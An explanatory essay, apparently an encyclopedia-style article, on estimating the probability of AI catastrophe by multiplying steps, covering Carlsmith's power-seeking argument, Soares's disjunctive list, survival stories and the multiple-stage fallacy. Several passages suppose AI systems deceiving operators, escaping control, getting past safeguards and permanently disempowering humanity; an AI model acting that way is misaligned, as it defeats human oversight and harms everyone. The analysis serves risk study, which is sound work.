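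Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed on step 5, the probability that damage on that scale would lead to permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith put it at 40 per cent and the superforecasters at 5 per cent. The superforecasters also gave only 40 per cent to step 6. Carlsmith regards that step as largely a question of ethics, and he saw little reason to defer on it to people chosen for their skill at forecasting.

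Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives 0.2 per cent, a fifth of the 1 per cent they gave for the whole argument. The difference need not be a mistake, because the median for each step can come from a different person, so the product may not match anybody's view. The survey also asked whether forecasters' direct estimates differed from the products of their estimates for each step, because Carlsmith was concerned that a long list of steps would push the numbers down. A reader could quote either figure as the superforecasters' answer.

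Carlsmith moved somewhat towards their view, but not far. He found few of their written arguments persuasive, he was unsure how well a record on short-range questions predicts accuracy about 2070, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less than he does. A separate exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, gives some support to the second reason. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters there gave probabilities of 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 per cent to the scores that AI models later reached on three tests. Experts in the field gave 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent, so they also underestimated progress, but by less. These results are only weak evidence in the dispute with Carlsmith, however, because they concern how fast AI improves, and nobody has a record of forecasting events like step 5.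 The speed of improvement matters most for step 1, where the superforecasters gave a higher probability than Carlsmith did.

### Krishnan's Strange equation

Carlsmith does not present his argument as a version of the Drake equation. Rohit Krishnan does. In *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*, an essay on his website Strange Loop Canon, he looked for an AI counterpart to Drake's formula, found none, and wrote his own:

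Scary AI = I × A1 × A2 × U1 × U2 × A3 × S × D × F

The nine factors are the probabilities that an AI has real intelligence (I); is agentic, acting on its own goals (A1); can act in the world (A2); is uncontrollable (U1); is unique, with no rival AIs to check it (U2); has an alien morality (A3); improves itself (S); deceives people (D); and develops fast (F). Krishnan's values gave a result well below Carlsmith's. He began the essay thinking that concerns about AI safety seemed silly, but says that just listing the variables made him "vastly more sympathetic" to those concerns.

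The weak point is Krishnan's assumption that the factors are independent. Krishnan reasons that, for example, an AI could be deceptive without being uncontrollable, but that shows only that one can occur without the other. A person can be tall without being heavy, but tall people are heavier on average. Similarly, an AI that deceives its operators is surely more likely to escape their control.

If nine factors each have a probability of 50 per cent and are independent, the probability of all nine is 1 in 512, or about 0.2 per cent. If they always occur together, it is 50 per cent. Krishnan accepts that the correlations become strong for extremely capable AI, but adds that anyone who keeps the other factors in mind will adjust each number up or down. Numbers adjusted in this way would be conditional probabilities, which can be multiplied without assuming independence.

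The equation also treats every factor as necessary for a catastrophe. If one is not, including it makes the product too low. Krishnan himself mentions the argument that several AIs might coordinate, in which case an AI would not have to be unique to be dangerous.

### Ten conditions for transformative AI by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, uses a longer chain. It forecasts whether transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive by 2043, not whether it will cause a catastrophe. To meet the paper's standard, AI must by then be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and people must already be using it at scale. Replacing every human driver with self-driving vehicles would not be enough.

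| Condition, given the earlier ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
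| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4 per cent. The panel of judges had put the probability of AGI by 2043 at about 10 to 45 per cent.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that a framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten conditions at 80 per cent each multiply to only 11 per cent. They argue that their conditions are general enough to cover every realistic path to the goal, and that their probabilities are conditional. For example, they expect war and regulation to become more likely as AGI approaches, because governments and workers will feel threatened, and they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants far faster than they do today. This defence is reasonable, but although it shows that they thought about the conditions, it doesn't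 show that they adjusted the numbers by enough.

The lowest factor, 16 per cent for running costs, comes from combining a distribution for the computing an AGI would need with one for hardware progress. The paper used the human brain as a guide to the computing needed, and gave an 80 per cent chance that the true requirement lies within four orders of magnitude of the brain's in either direction. It estimated that computer hardware was about five orders of magnitude less efficient than brains and would improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude in fifteen years. Because the range for computing needs is so wide, the 16 per cent depends heavily on how brains compare with computers, which nobody knows well.

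By 2026 the first two conditions look more likely than they did in 2023, because AI software has continued to improve quickly. But even if both were certain, the product would rise only from 0.4 to 1.7 per cent. If the running-cost condition were also certain, the product would be about 10 per cent. The remaining conditions concern robots, factories, power supplies and political events, and better software is only indirect evidence about those. The last five cannot be settled before 2043, since a war or a depression could come at any time before then.

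The 0.4 per cent is not a suitable value for Carlsmith's first step. That step requires APS systems to be financially feasible to build by 2070, and they need to excel only at some tasks that bring power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves point out that an AI that used its abilities once, to attack humanity, would not need to be cheap or versatile.

### A count and a probability

Drake's result, N, is a count and can be 50 million or 0.01. Three of his factors (the rate of star formation, the number of planets and the lifetime in years) can be greater than 1 and raise the product. Carlsmith's result is a probability, and none of his factors can exceed 1, so each further requirement can only lower the product or leave it unchanged.

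Carlsmith's product also differs from Drake's in leaving out part of what people want to know. In a steady state, Drake's seven factors multiply to N by definition, so no civilizations are left out. Carlsmith's six multiply by definition to the probability that all six events happen. The full probability of an AI catastrophe is that product plus whatever other routes add.

Both kinds of estimate contain judgements that nobody can check one by one, although Drake's fractions describe large numbers of stars and planets. Astronomers could measure the fraction of stars with planets by looking at many stars, but Carlsmith's probabilities concern a single future. He chose 2070 partly so that many readers would live to see his claims confirmed or refuted, but if APS systems become feasible by then, their arrival will not show whether 65 per cent was the right probability. If they don't, no one will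 ever observe steps 2 to 6 under the conditions he set for them.

Carlsmith states his conditions more clearly than Drake. Drake's later fractions are conditional too, but his formula doesn't show it. Carlsmith lists beside each step the earlier steps that it assumes. A reader who thinks 65 per cent is too high for a trillion dollars of damage can see that the figure applies only to a world where dangerous systems are easier to build than safe ones and people have strong incentives to use them.

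A reader of Krishnan's essay raised another difference in a comment. Drake's factors do not depend on the people estimating them, but the factors in an AI estimate depend on what humans do, including how well they learn to solve the problems AI creates. Several of Carlsmith's steps already include guesses about human behavior, such as whether companies and governments will respond to early accidents. If people take a high estimate seriously and respond better, the later steps become less likely than estimated.

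## Choosing the steps

Joseph Carlsmith lists steps that lead towards a catastrophe, a direction Eli Lifland objected to. A list can instead contain steps that lead towards survival, and this choice can greatly change the answer before anyone argues about the values assigned to the steps.

Suppose that six events matter, and that each has a probability of 60 per cent given the earlier ones. The probability that all six happen is

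0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 per cent.

If a catastrophe needs all six events, its probability is 4.7 per cent. This is a conjunctive model of catastrophe, in which several things must all happen. If survival needs all six, its probability is 4.7 per cent and the probability of catastrophe is 95.3 per cent. This is a disjunctive model of catastrophe, in which any one of several things is enough, here the failure of any of the six events.

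### Defining the outcome

An estimator has to decide what counts as a catastrophe and by what date. Carlsmith asked about permanent disempowerment by 2070. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask whether humanity will survive AI for a few thousand years. They count three outcomes as failing to survive: extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They don't count a future in which AI systems govern the world but leave people free in their personal lives. Carlsmith would probably include that future in his fifth step and decide in his sixth whether it was a catastrophe.

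The period alone can make a large difference to the total risk. A steady risk of 1 per cent per century adds up to about half a per cent over fifty years and 26 per cent over three thousand years. Two people who agree on the annual risk could therefore publish very different totals if they choose different periods.

### Listing the routes

Carlsmith's six steps describe one route to catastrophe. If a second route has a probability of its own, and the two are independent, the probability of a catastrophe by at least one of them is

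1 − (1 − a)(1 − b),

where a and b are the probabilities of the two routes. The product (1 − a)(1 − b) is the chance that neither happens. If Carlsmith's route has a probability of 5 per cent and another, such as a group of people using AI to seize power, has 10 per cent, the total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5 per cent. Ten independent routes at 5 per cent each give 40 per cent, so a list with only one of them on it would be too low by a factor of eight.

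Independence is often a poor assumption. Weak security at AI companies, for example, could make both routes more likely. The total would be 10 per cent if the first route only ever happened when the second did, and 15 per cent if they could never happen together. In general, the total is the probability of the first route, a, plus the probability that the first route fails and the second happens. Calculating this requires the probability of the second route given that the first has failed.

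In Drake's equation the adjustment is simpler, because N is a count. If civilizations can arise both on planets like Earth and in oceans under the ice of moons, the estimator calculates a number for each and adds the two numbers.

Missing routes are easier to find by working backwards from the outcome, because someone who reasons forwards from present-day AI systems tends to follow the first plausible story to its end. For example, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an informal essay from Windows on Theory, assumes that within the next decade or so the arrival of AGI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, and looks for scenarios that could have led there.

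A single step can also come true in several ways. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an AGI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans, and that any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. If there are three such advantages, each with an independent probability of 30 per cent, the step has a probability of 66 per cent, but an estimator who considered only one of them would put it at 30 per cent.

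### Rare Earth and the added conditions

The effect of adding conditions is clearest in the Rare Earth hypothesis, which the palaeontologist Peter Ward and the astronomer Donald Brownlee proposed in their book *Rare Earth* (2000). They thought that microbes might be common in the galaxy, but that complex life needs a long series of lucky circumstances. In their view, a planet must be in a part of the galaxy with enough heavy elements and not too much radiation. It also needs a large moon to steady its tilt, a giant planet like Jupiter to divert asteroids, and few mass extinctions.

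One version of Ward and Brownlee's argument starts with 500 billion stars, each with one planet at a suitable distance, and multiplies by nine fractions. If the fractions multiply to one in ten billion, the galaxy has 50 planets with complex life. If they multiply to one in a trillion, Earth is probably the only one. Ward and Brownlee did not calculate a total themselves, because they could only guess several of the values. The product can be very small even if no single fraction is, since nine fractions of about 8 per cent each multiply to one in ten billion.

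A condition belongs on the list only if complex life requires it. The astronomer David Darling objected that every planet has peculiarities, and that Ward and Brownlee had selected the ones on Earth that suited their case. They needed to show that these features were essential as well as unusual. A large moon may be rare, but if complex life can exist without one, including that factor wrongly lowers the result.

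The biologist Jack Cohen and the mathematician Ian Stewart made a broader objection in *Evolving the Alien* (2002), rejecting the assumption that life can evolve only in surroundings like those on Earth. If they are right, even perfect values for every Rare Earth factor would give only the number of Earth-like planets with complex life, because the equation has no term for other planets with complex life. Those other planets could easily outnumber the Earth-like ones. Small, dim stars are roughly four-fifths of all stars, and supporters of the hypothesis generally rule them out. If one in a million of 400 billion such stars had a planet with complex life, that would add 400,000 planets to the 50.

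Stern and Gerya (2024), in *The importance of continents, oceans and plate tectonics*, extended the approach to Drake's own equation. They replaced fi, the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves, with two factors. The first is the fraction of habitable planets that have both continents and oceans, and the second is the fraction of those on which plate tectonics, the slow movement of large pieces of crust, has operated for at least 500 million years. They argue that complex life needs the nutrients, oxygen and changing habitats that moving plates provide, and that a species can develop technology such as fire and electricity only on land.

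For the first new factor, they calculated how much surface water a planet can have without losing either its dry land or its plate tectonics, and compared this with the much wider range of amounts that planets might receive as they form. This gave a factor between 0.00016 and 0.011. A published simulation of planets around small stars gave 0.0006 to 0.0022, within that range. They set an upper limit of 0.17 for the second factor, because only about a third of stars seem to have a suitable composition and about half of rocky planets may be too small. The product of the two factors is less than 0.00003 at the low end and less than 0.002 at the high end.

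The Green Bank participants had set fi at 1. With the other 1961 values unchanged, the new factors lower the estimate from between 20 and 50,000,000 civilizations to between 0.0006 and 100,000. Stern and Gerya present this scarcity as a possible solution to the Fermi paradox. However, their evidence that plate tectonics is necessary comes only from Earth. They date its modern form to between 1 billion and 541 million years ago, when animals appeared, but they acknowledge that many geologists think it began more than 2.5 billion years ago. If those geologists are right, the start of plate tectonics did not coincide with the appearance of animals.

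### Splitting a step without repeating it

In principle, the number of steps does not affect the result. A step with a probability of 60 per cent can become two steps of about 77.5 per cent each, and the product is still 60 per cent. In practice, someone who gave 60 per cent to the whole may also give 60 per cent to each half, and the product falls to 36 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls reaching a falsely low probability in this way the multiple-stage fallacy, and an estimator risks it whenever they add steps.

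Splitting a step is worthwhile if there is separate evidence about its parts. Nobody knows how to estimate fi directly, but geologists can calculate how much water would submerge a continent. Splitting also helps if people disagree about one part and not the other, as they did about Carlsmith's fourth and fifth steps.

The Rare Earth factors also show how one condition can appear twice in a list. Giant planets are on the list because they divert asteroids, which cause mass extinctions, but a low number of mass extinctions is also a separate factor. That second factor has to be conditional on the first, as Drake's fc is on fi, so it must be the fraction of planets with few mass extinctions among those that have a giant neighbour.

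Cappelen and colleagues give a good test for overlap. A boat from either of two companies can rescue a castaway. If both send boats, it makes no difference which company is credited with the rescue. Calculating the castaway's chances requires the probability that the second company sends a boat when the first does not.

### Soares's list of what must go right

Nate Soares, the reviewer of Carlsmith's report who gave the highest total, found that some people mistook his pessimism for a prediction of an unlikely series of disasters. He replied in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, published under the username So8res (2022), that most possible futures end in ruin, which he considered more than 90 per cent likely "in our lifetimes", and that survival requires a long series of things to go right.

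Soares listed about fifteen requirements under three headings. The state of the world must allow someone to use AGI to make things safe, which requires a workable plan, a leading organization that accepts it and has time to carry it out, and governments that do not get in the way. Researchers must solve alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system's goals compatible with human interests, and notice every lethal difficulty early enough to deal with it. Finally, the organization itself must work well. Its managers must tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and its staff must not leak the technology. Soares gave no probabilities for the individual requirements and called the list a toy model.

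The obvious objection is that he made the reverse of the mistake he warned others about, by multiplying many low chances of success as if they were independent. He agreed that the requirements are correlated, because a civilization competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others. He concluded that adding requirements could never push the probability of survival below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence.

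This reply is correct, and the correlation makes a large numerical difference. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity is very competent and meets each of fifteen requirements with a probability of 95 per cent. Otherwise it meets each with a probability of 50 per cent. The chance of meeting all fifteen is then about 4.6 per cent, almost all of it from the competent case. An estimator who ignores the correlation and averages the two cases first gets 54.5 per cent for each requirement and about 0.01 per cent for all fifteen, which makes survival look about four hundred times less likely.

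The list has two weaknesses apart from correlation. Soares admits that some requirements can substitute for others, since a good enough technical solution might make careful management unnecessary. Treating all fifteen as strictly necessary for survival therefore makes ruin look too likely. Second, a commenter called titotal pointed out that the argument depends on an unlisted premise, that an early AI system with the wrong goals would succeed in defeating humanity. If the probability of that were 50 per cent instead of nearly 100, a 90 per cent chance of ruin would fall to 45 per cent.

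Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is a low bar. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed 2,500 years of human play at the board game Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. This is a reason to give the premise a high probability, but in Go the whole board is visible and an opponent cannot shut the program down. The premise is close to Carlsmith's fifth step, to which he gave 40 per cent and the superforecasters gave 5 per cent, so it is the one a list most needs to include.

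### Four survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues also start from survival, but they list alternative "survival stories", any one of which would be enough for humanity to survive. They do this partly to shift the burden of proof. A story about how AI destroys humanity sounds speculative, and sceptics can dismiss it without giving one of their own. If they are asked how humanity survives, they have to defend a story that may be just as speculative.

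| Story | How humanity survives | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | Money and talent are pouring in, and AI can help to improve AI |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | People disagree about the danger, and developers are in a race |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity | AI systems and people may compete for resources and control |
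| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Every safeguard sometimes fails, and small risks build up over thousands of years |

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. P(doom), an informal name for the probability that AI destroys humanity, is therefore

P(doom) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails, given that the technical one has) × P(alignment fails, given that both plateaus have) × P(oversight fails, given that the other three have).

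The paper compares the stories to four coins. Humanity survives if the first lands heads, and otherwise has to toss the next. Each coin has its own bias, and humanity is doomed only if all four land tails. The table gives the paper's examples, with each story's chance of success if those above it have failed.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
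|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| P(doom) | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's P(doom) is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, because the pessimist puts each of the four chances of failure nine times higher and the four are multiplied together. Someone who gives each story a 5 to 25 per cent chance of success gets a P(doom) between 32 and 81 per cent (the paper misprints the lower figure as 24).

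Although the paper is about survival, its formula has the same structure as Carlsmith's, because doom requires four failures in a row and his catastrophe requires six events in a row. Each of his steps can also be turned into a survival story in which that step doesn't happen, with probabilities of 35, 20, 60, 35, 60 and 5 per cent. The totals in the table are mostly higher than his because there are fewer factors and the period is thousands of years instead of decades.

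Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5 per cent, and that anyone who denies this must be unreasonably confident. They suppose a reader thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that one of the two plateaus will hold. To keep P(doom) under 5 per cent, the reader then has to give alignment or oversight at least a 75 per cent chance of working. Each of these figures covers two stories, so an optimist needs only slightly better than even odds on each story. Two stories at 55 per cent each give about 80 per cent, and two at 50 give 75. The paper's case for a high risk depends on its arguments that even odds are too generous, and those arguments are much stronger over thousands of years than over the next fifty.

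Omitting a survival story makes P(doom) too high, the opposite of the error in Carlsmith's figure, which was too low because it left out a route to catastrophe. The paper acknowledges that there may be other stories. A fifth story with a 50 per cent chance of coming true would halve every total in the table.

One story can also change how likely another is. In one of the paper's scenarios, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Since nothing terrible happens, nobody bans the research, and ten years later a more powerful system gets past the safeguards. Better oversight has thus made a cultural plateau less likely. Anyone who raises the value for one story should therefore check whether the values for the others are still right.

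### Where each structure fits

If an estimator has no evidence and assigns 50 per cent to every factor, Carlsmith's six steps give a 1.6 per cent chance of catastrophe and the four survival stories give 6.25 per cent. Soares's three headings give 87.5 per cent, and his fifteen separate requirements give 99.997 per cent.

Carlsmith's structure fits best if the danger has to pass through several stages and people could stop it at any of them. A burglar who must get past a gate, a lock and an alarm fails if any one of them works. The four survival stories also suit this situation, and they require the estimator to name each barrier. Soares's structure is better if disaster happens unless people act, and prevention has several parts that all have to work. A parachutist needs a sound canopy, correct packing and a working release, and a fault in any of them can be fatal.

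Carlsmith and Soares disagree about what would usually happen if a powerful AI system were built in the ordinary way. If it would usually be safe, a catastrophe requires a chain of errors. But if it would usually try to take power and be able to, avoiding a catastrophe requires a chain of successes. Neither list settles the disagreement, because each choice of steps already depends on an assumption about which is true.

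The real situation may well combine both structures. A disaster at one AI company might require six things to go wrong, with a combined probability of 4.7 per cent. If ten companies ran that risk independently, the probability of at least one disaster would be 38 per cent. Because the companies copy one another's methods, their failures would probably be correlated, which would lower the total, but it could still be well above 4.7 per cent.

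### Weighting several models

An estimator who can't decide between structures can weight each by how likely it is to be right and average the results, which is better than choosing one and ignoring the others. With a weight of 50 per cent on Carlsmith's 5 per cent, 40 on the moderate optimist's 6.25 and 10 on Soares's 90, the average is 14 per cent. Soares informally does something similar when he attributes most of humanity's remaining chance of survival to the possibility that he is wrong about its competence or that his whole model is mistaken.

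The weights are guesses too, and they can affect the total more than all the work on the steps. In the example, the model with a tenth of the weight contributes 9 of the 14 percentage points. Doubling its weight and reducing Carlsmith's by the same amount raises the total to 22.5. The three figures also describe different things, since one runs to 2070, one covers thousands of years and one concerns a lifetime. The estimator should restate them for the same outcome and period before combining them, which may mean redoing most of the steps.

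Weighting the models equally gives the most influence to whoever writes the most models. The plain average of the three figures is about 34 per cent. Adding a second version of Soares's list with the same total would raise it to 48 per cent without any new information about AI.

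## Putting a probability on each step

Each step should be assigned its probability in a world where all the earlier steps have happened, and that world may differ greatly from today's. Joseph Carlsmith's fifth step is the probability that AI systems seeking power will permanently disempower humanity. Estimating it means imagining that people are already using such systems, that safe ones have proved much harder to build, and that some of the unsafe ones have caused more than a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who asks only how likely disempowerment seems now is answering a different question and will probably give a lower number.

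### How one step changes the next

Suppose that 100 experimental drugs each go through two trials. Forty pass the first trial, forty pass the second, and 32 pass both. Of the 40 drugs that passed the first trial, 32 passed the second, which is 80 per cent. A drug's chance of passing both is therefore

0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32, or 32 per cent.

Someone who forgets the condition will notice that 40 of the 100 drugs pass the second trial and calculate

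0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16, or 16 per cent,

which is half the right answer.

Passing the first trial showed that a drug probably works, and a drug that works will probably pass again. The trial did not improve any of the drugs. In other cases the earlier step has a causal effect on the later one, as when an accident leads to a new law.

Carlsmith's fifth step involves both effects. A trillion dollars of damage would show that AI systems can get past human defences, which makes disempowerment more likely, but it would also alarm governments, which makes it less likely. As precedents for how governments might react, Carlsmith cites the nuclear accidents that led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and climate change, which governments have known about for decades without solving.

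### Yudkowsky's three errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named the multiple-stage fallacy. He complains that people can make almost anything look unlikely, even things that later happen, by splitting it into stages. The wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy* attributes the low probabilities to three errors.

The first error is too little conditioning. Even people who know the rule tend to adjust the later values too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one. The second is a preference for middling values. A person who never assigns a step more than 90 per cent can't get more than 53 per cent from six steps, or 35 per cent from ten, even for something that is certain to happen. According to the entry, people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this, because they have learned to distrust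 numbers like 95 per cent. The third error is to ignore alternative routes and treat a stage as necessary when the event could happen without it.

The multiplication itself is sound. The fallacy is a claim about how people choose stages and values, so it needs evidence about people.

### Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the election site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 Silver argued that Donald Trump would have to survive six stages to win the Republican nomination for president. He called them the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire (the first two states to vote), winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. He gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance at each stage, so the probability of the nomination was at most

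0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.016, or roughly 2 per cent.

By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's values for the last two multiply to 25 per cent, but prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events, implied a 75 per cent chance. The wiki entry suggests that the bettors' figure corresponded to about 80 per cent for winning enough delegates and 90 per cent for getting through the party convention. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a fight at the convention, so the sixth was unnecessary.

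The comparison with the markets is a little unfair to Silver. By March, bettors knew not only that Trump had passed four stages, but also how large his lead was and which rivals had dropped out. Silver's last two values had to cover all the ways Trump might have got that far, including narrow ones that would have left him weak. The right figure in August may therefore have been below 75 per cent. It is still hard to believe that it was as low as 25 per cent, because a candidate who has survived four stages at supposedly even odds is probably stronger than he looked.

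### What one nomination can prove

Trump's nomination counts against Silver's forecast of 2 per cent but does not refute it, since events with that probability happen one time in fifty. The nomination was six times as likely on a forecast of 12 per cent, so it should multiply an observer's odds in favour of that forecast over Silver's by six. It favours a forecast of 100 per cent even more, because a single event that happens always gives the most support to the highest probability, however the forecaster arrived at it.

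Yudkowsky also picked a case in which the unlikely event happened. According to *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016), Silver's team had compared Trump to two earlier candidates, Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann. Six stages at 50 per cent would have given each of them 2 per cent as well, but because both lost, nobody would have used those forecasts to illustrate a fallacy. Showing that the method generally gives probabilities that are too low would require many such forecasts and a count of how often the events happened.

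Silver decided that he had made a mistake, and Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* lists the reasons he gave in an essay published in May 2016. He wrote that a probabilistic forecast is hard to judge from one event, but he still thought his early forecasts, which had not come from a statistical model, had been overconfident. Morris adds that Silver's team had given an impression of precision by turning "subjective odds" into percentages, and that the modern nomination process, which dates only from 1972, had produced too little data for a proper model. *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), an online discussion of the essay, quotes Silver's view that 2 or 5 per cent had been too low, but that 10 or 15 per cent would have been "entirely appropriate".

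In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, a post on the rival forecasting site Princeton Election Consortium, Wang (2016) was suspicious of a similar revised figure, 10 to 12 per cent. He thought it was high enough to reduce the embarrassment but low enough to stay credible, and he doubted that Silver would have revised anything if Trump had lost. But the figure had some arithmetic behind it. A reader explained under the post that Silver had counted six to eight earlier candidates of Trump's kind, none of whom won. If every possible success rate is equally likely at the start, then after n failures and no successes the chance of success next time is 1/(n + 2), which is 12.5 per cent for six candidates and 10 per cent for eight. The result depends on which candidates count as being of Trump's kind, so it is partly a matter of judgement. But the calculation uses no stages, and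 its result is six to eight times the product of the six stages.

The gap between 25 and 75 per cent in March is therefore the best evidence against Silver's estimate, because it does not depend on the final outcome and it helps identify the stages where his values were probably wrong.

### Soares's review of Carlsmith

Nate Soares, the reviewer who gave the highest total for Carlsmith's argument, accused him of the same fallacy. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares used Carlsmith's shorter, three-step version. He put the probability that APS systems, the capable, planning AI systems that Carlsmith worries about, would arrive by 2070 at 85 per cent. He gave 95 per cent to the claim that safe ones would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive, and 95 per cent to the claim that the dangerous ones would disempower humanity.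 The product is 77 per cent. Most of the remaining 23 per cent came from the possibility that powerful AI would take longer to arrive than he expected.

Soares argued that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50 per cent. The answer then depends almost entirely on the number of steps. Six steps give about 1.6 per cent, and three give 12.5 per cent. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between these. Soares worried that Carlsmith's probabilities were "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy".

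This coincidence is weak evidence, because a range as wide as 1.6 to 12.5 per cent would include many honest answers. Carlsmith's own results also count against the charge. If the number of steps had decided his answer, the answer should have risen about eightfold when he went from six steps to three, but it fell slightly, from 5.1 to 4.6 per cent. However, he had tried to keep the two versions consistent, which could also explain why the results were so close.

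Soares tried the same test on himself. He quickly gave the six steps 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 per cent, which multiply to 69 per cent, and concluded that he too had failed to allow fully for the fallacy. That is 8 percentage points below his earlier 77 per cent, a drop in the direction he predicted but small compared with the gap between 77 and Carlsmith's 5. Most of that gap comes from the second and third steps, where Soares's values are about three and five times Carlsmith's. Unless Carlsmith's conditioning was badly wrong on both steps, the two men disagree about AI.

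### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith answered in notes alongside the review. He thought some predictions do need many separate things to happen. His example is the prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Multiplying is the right way to judge that prediction, and nobody would call the result too low. He also thought three steps were close to the minimum for his own subject, since AI has to arrive, making it safe has to be hard, and people have to fail at it.

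When the steps share a cause, Carlsmith recommends making the cause a step of its own. In Trump's case it might have been that he was a very effective campaigner. Suppose there was a 15 per cent chance of this, and that an effective campaigner passes each of six stages with a probability of 95 per cent, while anyone else passes each with a probability of 45 per cent. The chance of the nomination is then

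0.15 × 0.95⁶ + 0.85 × 0.45⁶ ≈ 0.117, or about 12 per cent.

Averaging the two cases first gives 52.5 per cent for each stage, and multiplying six of those together gives about 2 per cent. So Silver's 50 per cent may have been roughly right for each stage alone, but his product would still have been much too low.

Carlsmith suggested three common causes that might link his steps. AI might improve very quickly, civilization might be generally incompetent, or Yudkowsky might be right about most things. But he saw no strong link between how hard it is to make AI safe and either when AI arrives or how well institutions respond. If he is right about that, his steps are less correlated than Trump's primaries were, and the correction should be smaller.

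Carlsmith conceded more on the fifth step. Soares thought that few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so a world that had reached the fourth step would usually be about to complete the fifth. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been thinking of revising his probability to reflect a closer connection between the two steps.

They still disagreed about how people would react to a disaster short of extinction. Soares called the coronavirus pandemic a ten-trillion-dollar warning, and predicted that governments would not even ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but pointed to the strong public reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. If an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he expected research bans and even threats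 of war against countries that built large computing clusters. Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough, but thought it would almost never happen, because a system that powerful would usually go further. Both men had conditioned on the earlier steps but imagined different worlds when they did so, and multiplying the probabilities correctly doesn't show which world is more realistic.

### People overrate long chains

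Psychologists have studied how people judge compound events, though mostly with much simpler examples than AI catastrophe. Maya Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, offered people a choice of bets on marbles drawn from bags. In one bet they won if a single draw from a bag with equal numbers of red and white marbles was red, a chance of 50 per cent. In another they won only if seven draws in a row were red, from a bag in which 90 per cent of the marbles were red and each marble went back in after it was drawn. The chance of that is

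0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48, or 48 per cent.

Most people preferred the seven draws, although they were slightly less likely to win.

People made the opposite error with an event that could happen in several ways. They preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10 per cent red, even though that bet had a 52 per cent chance of winning. The usual explanation is that people start from the probability of one draw, 90 or 10 per cent, and adjust it too little. Because the bets were so close in probability, a wrong choice barely reduced the chance of winning, and the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size.

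Detail can make a chain even more convincing. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment at a 1982 conference of forecasters. One group gave an average probability of 0.14 per cent that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group gave an average of 0.47 per cent that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second estimate was more than three times as high, although an invasion followed by a suspension cannot be more likely than a suspension alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made the story easier to believe.

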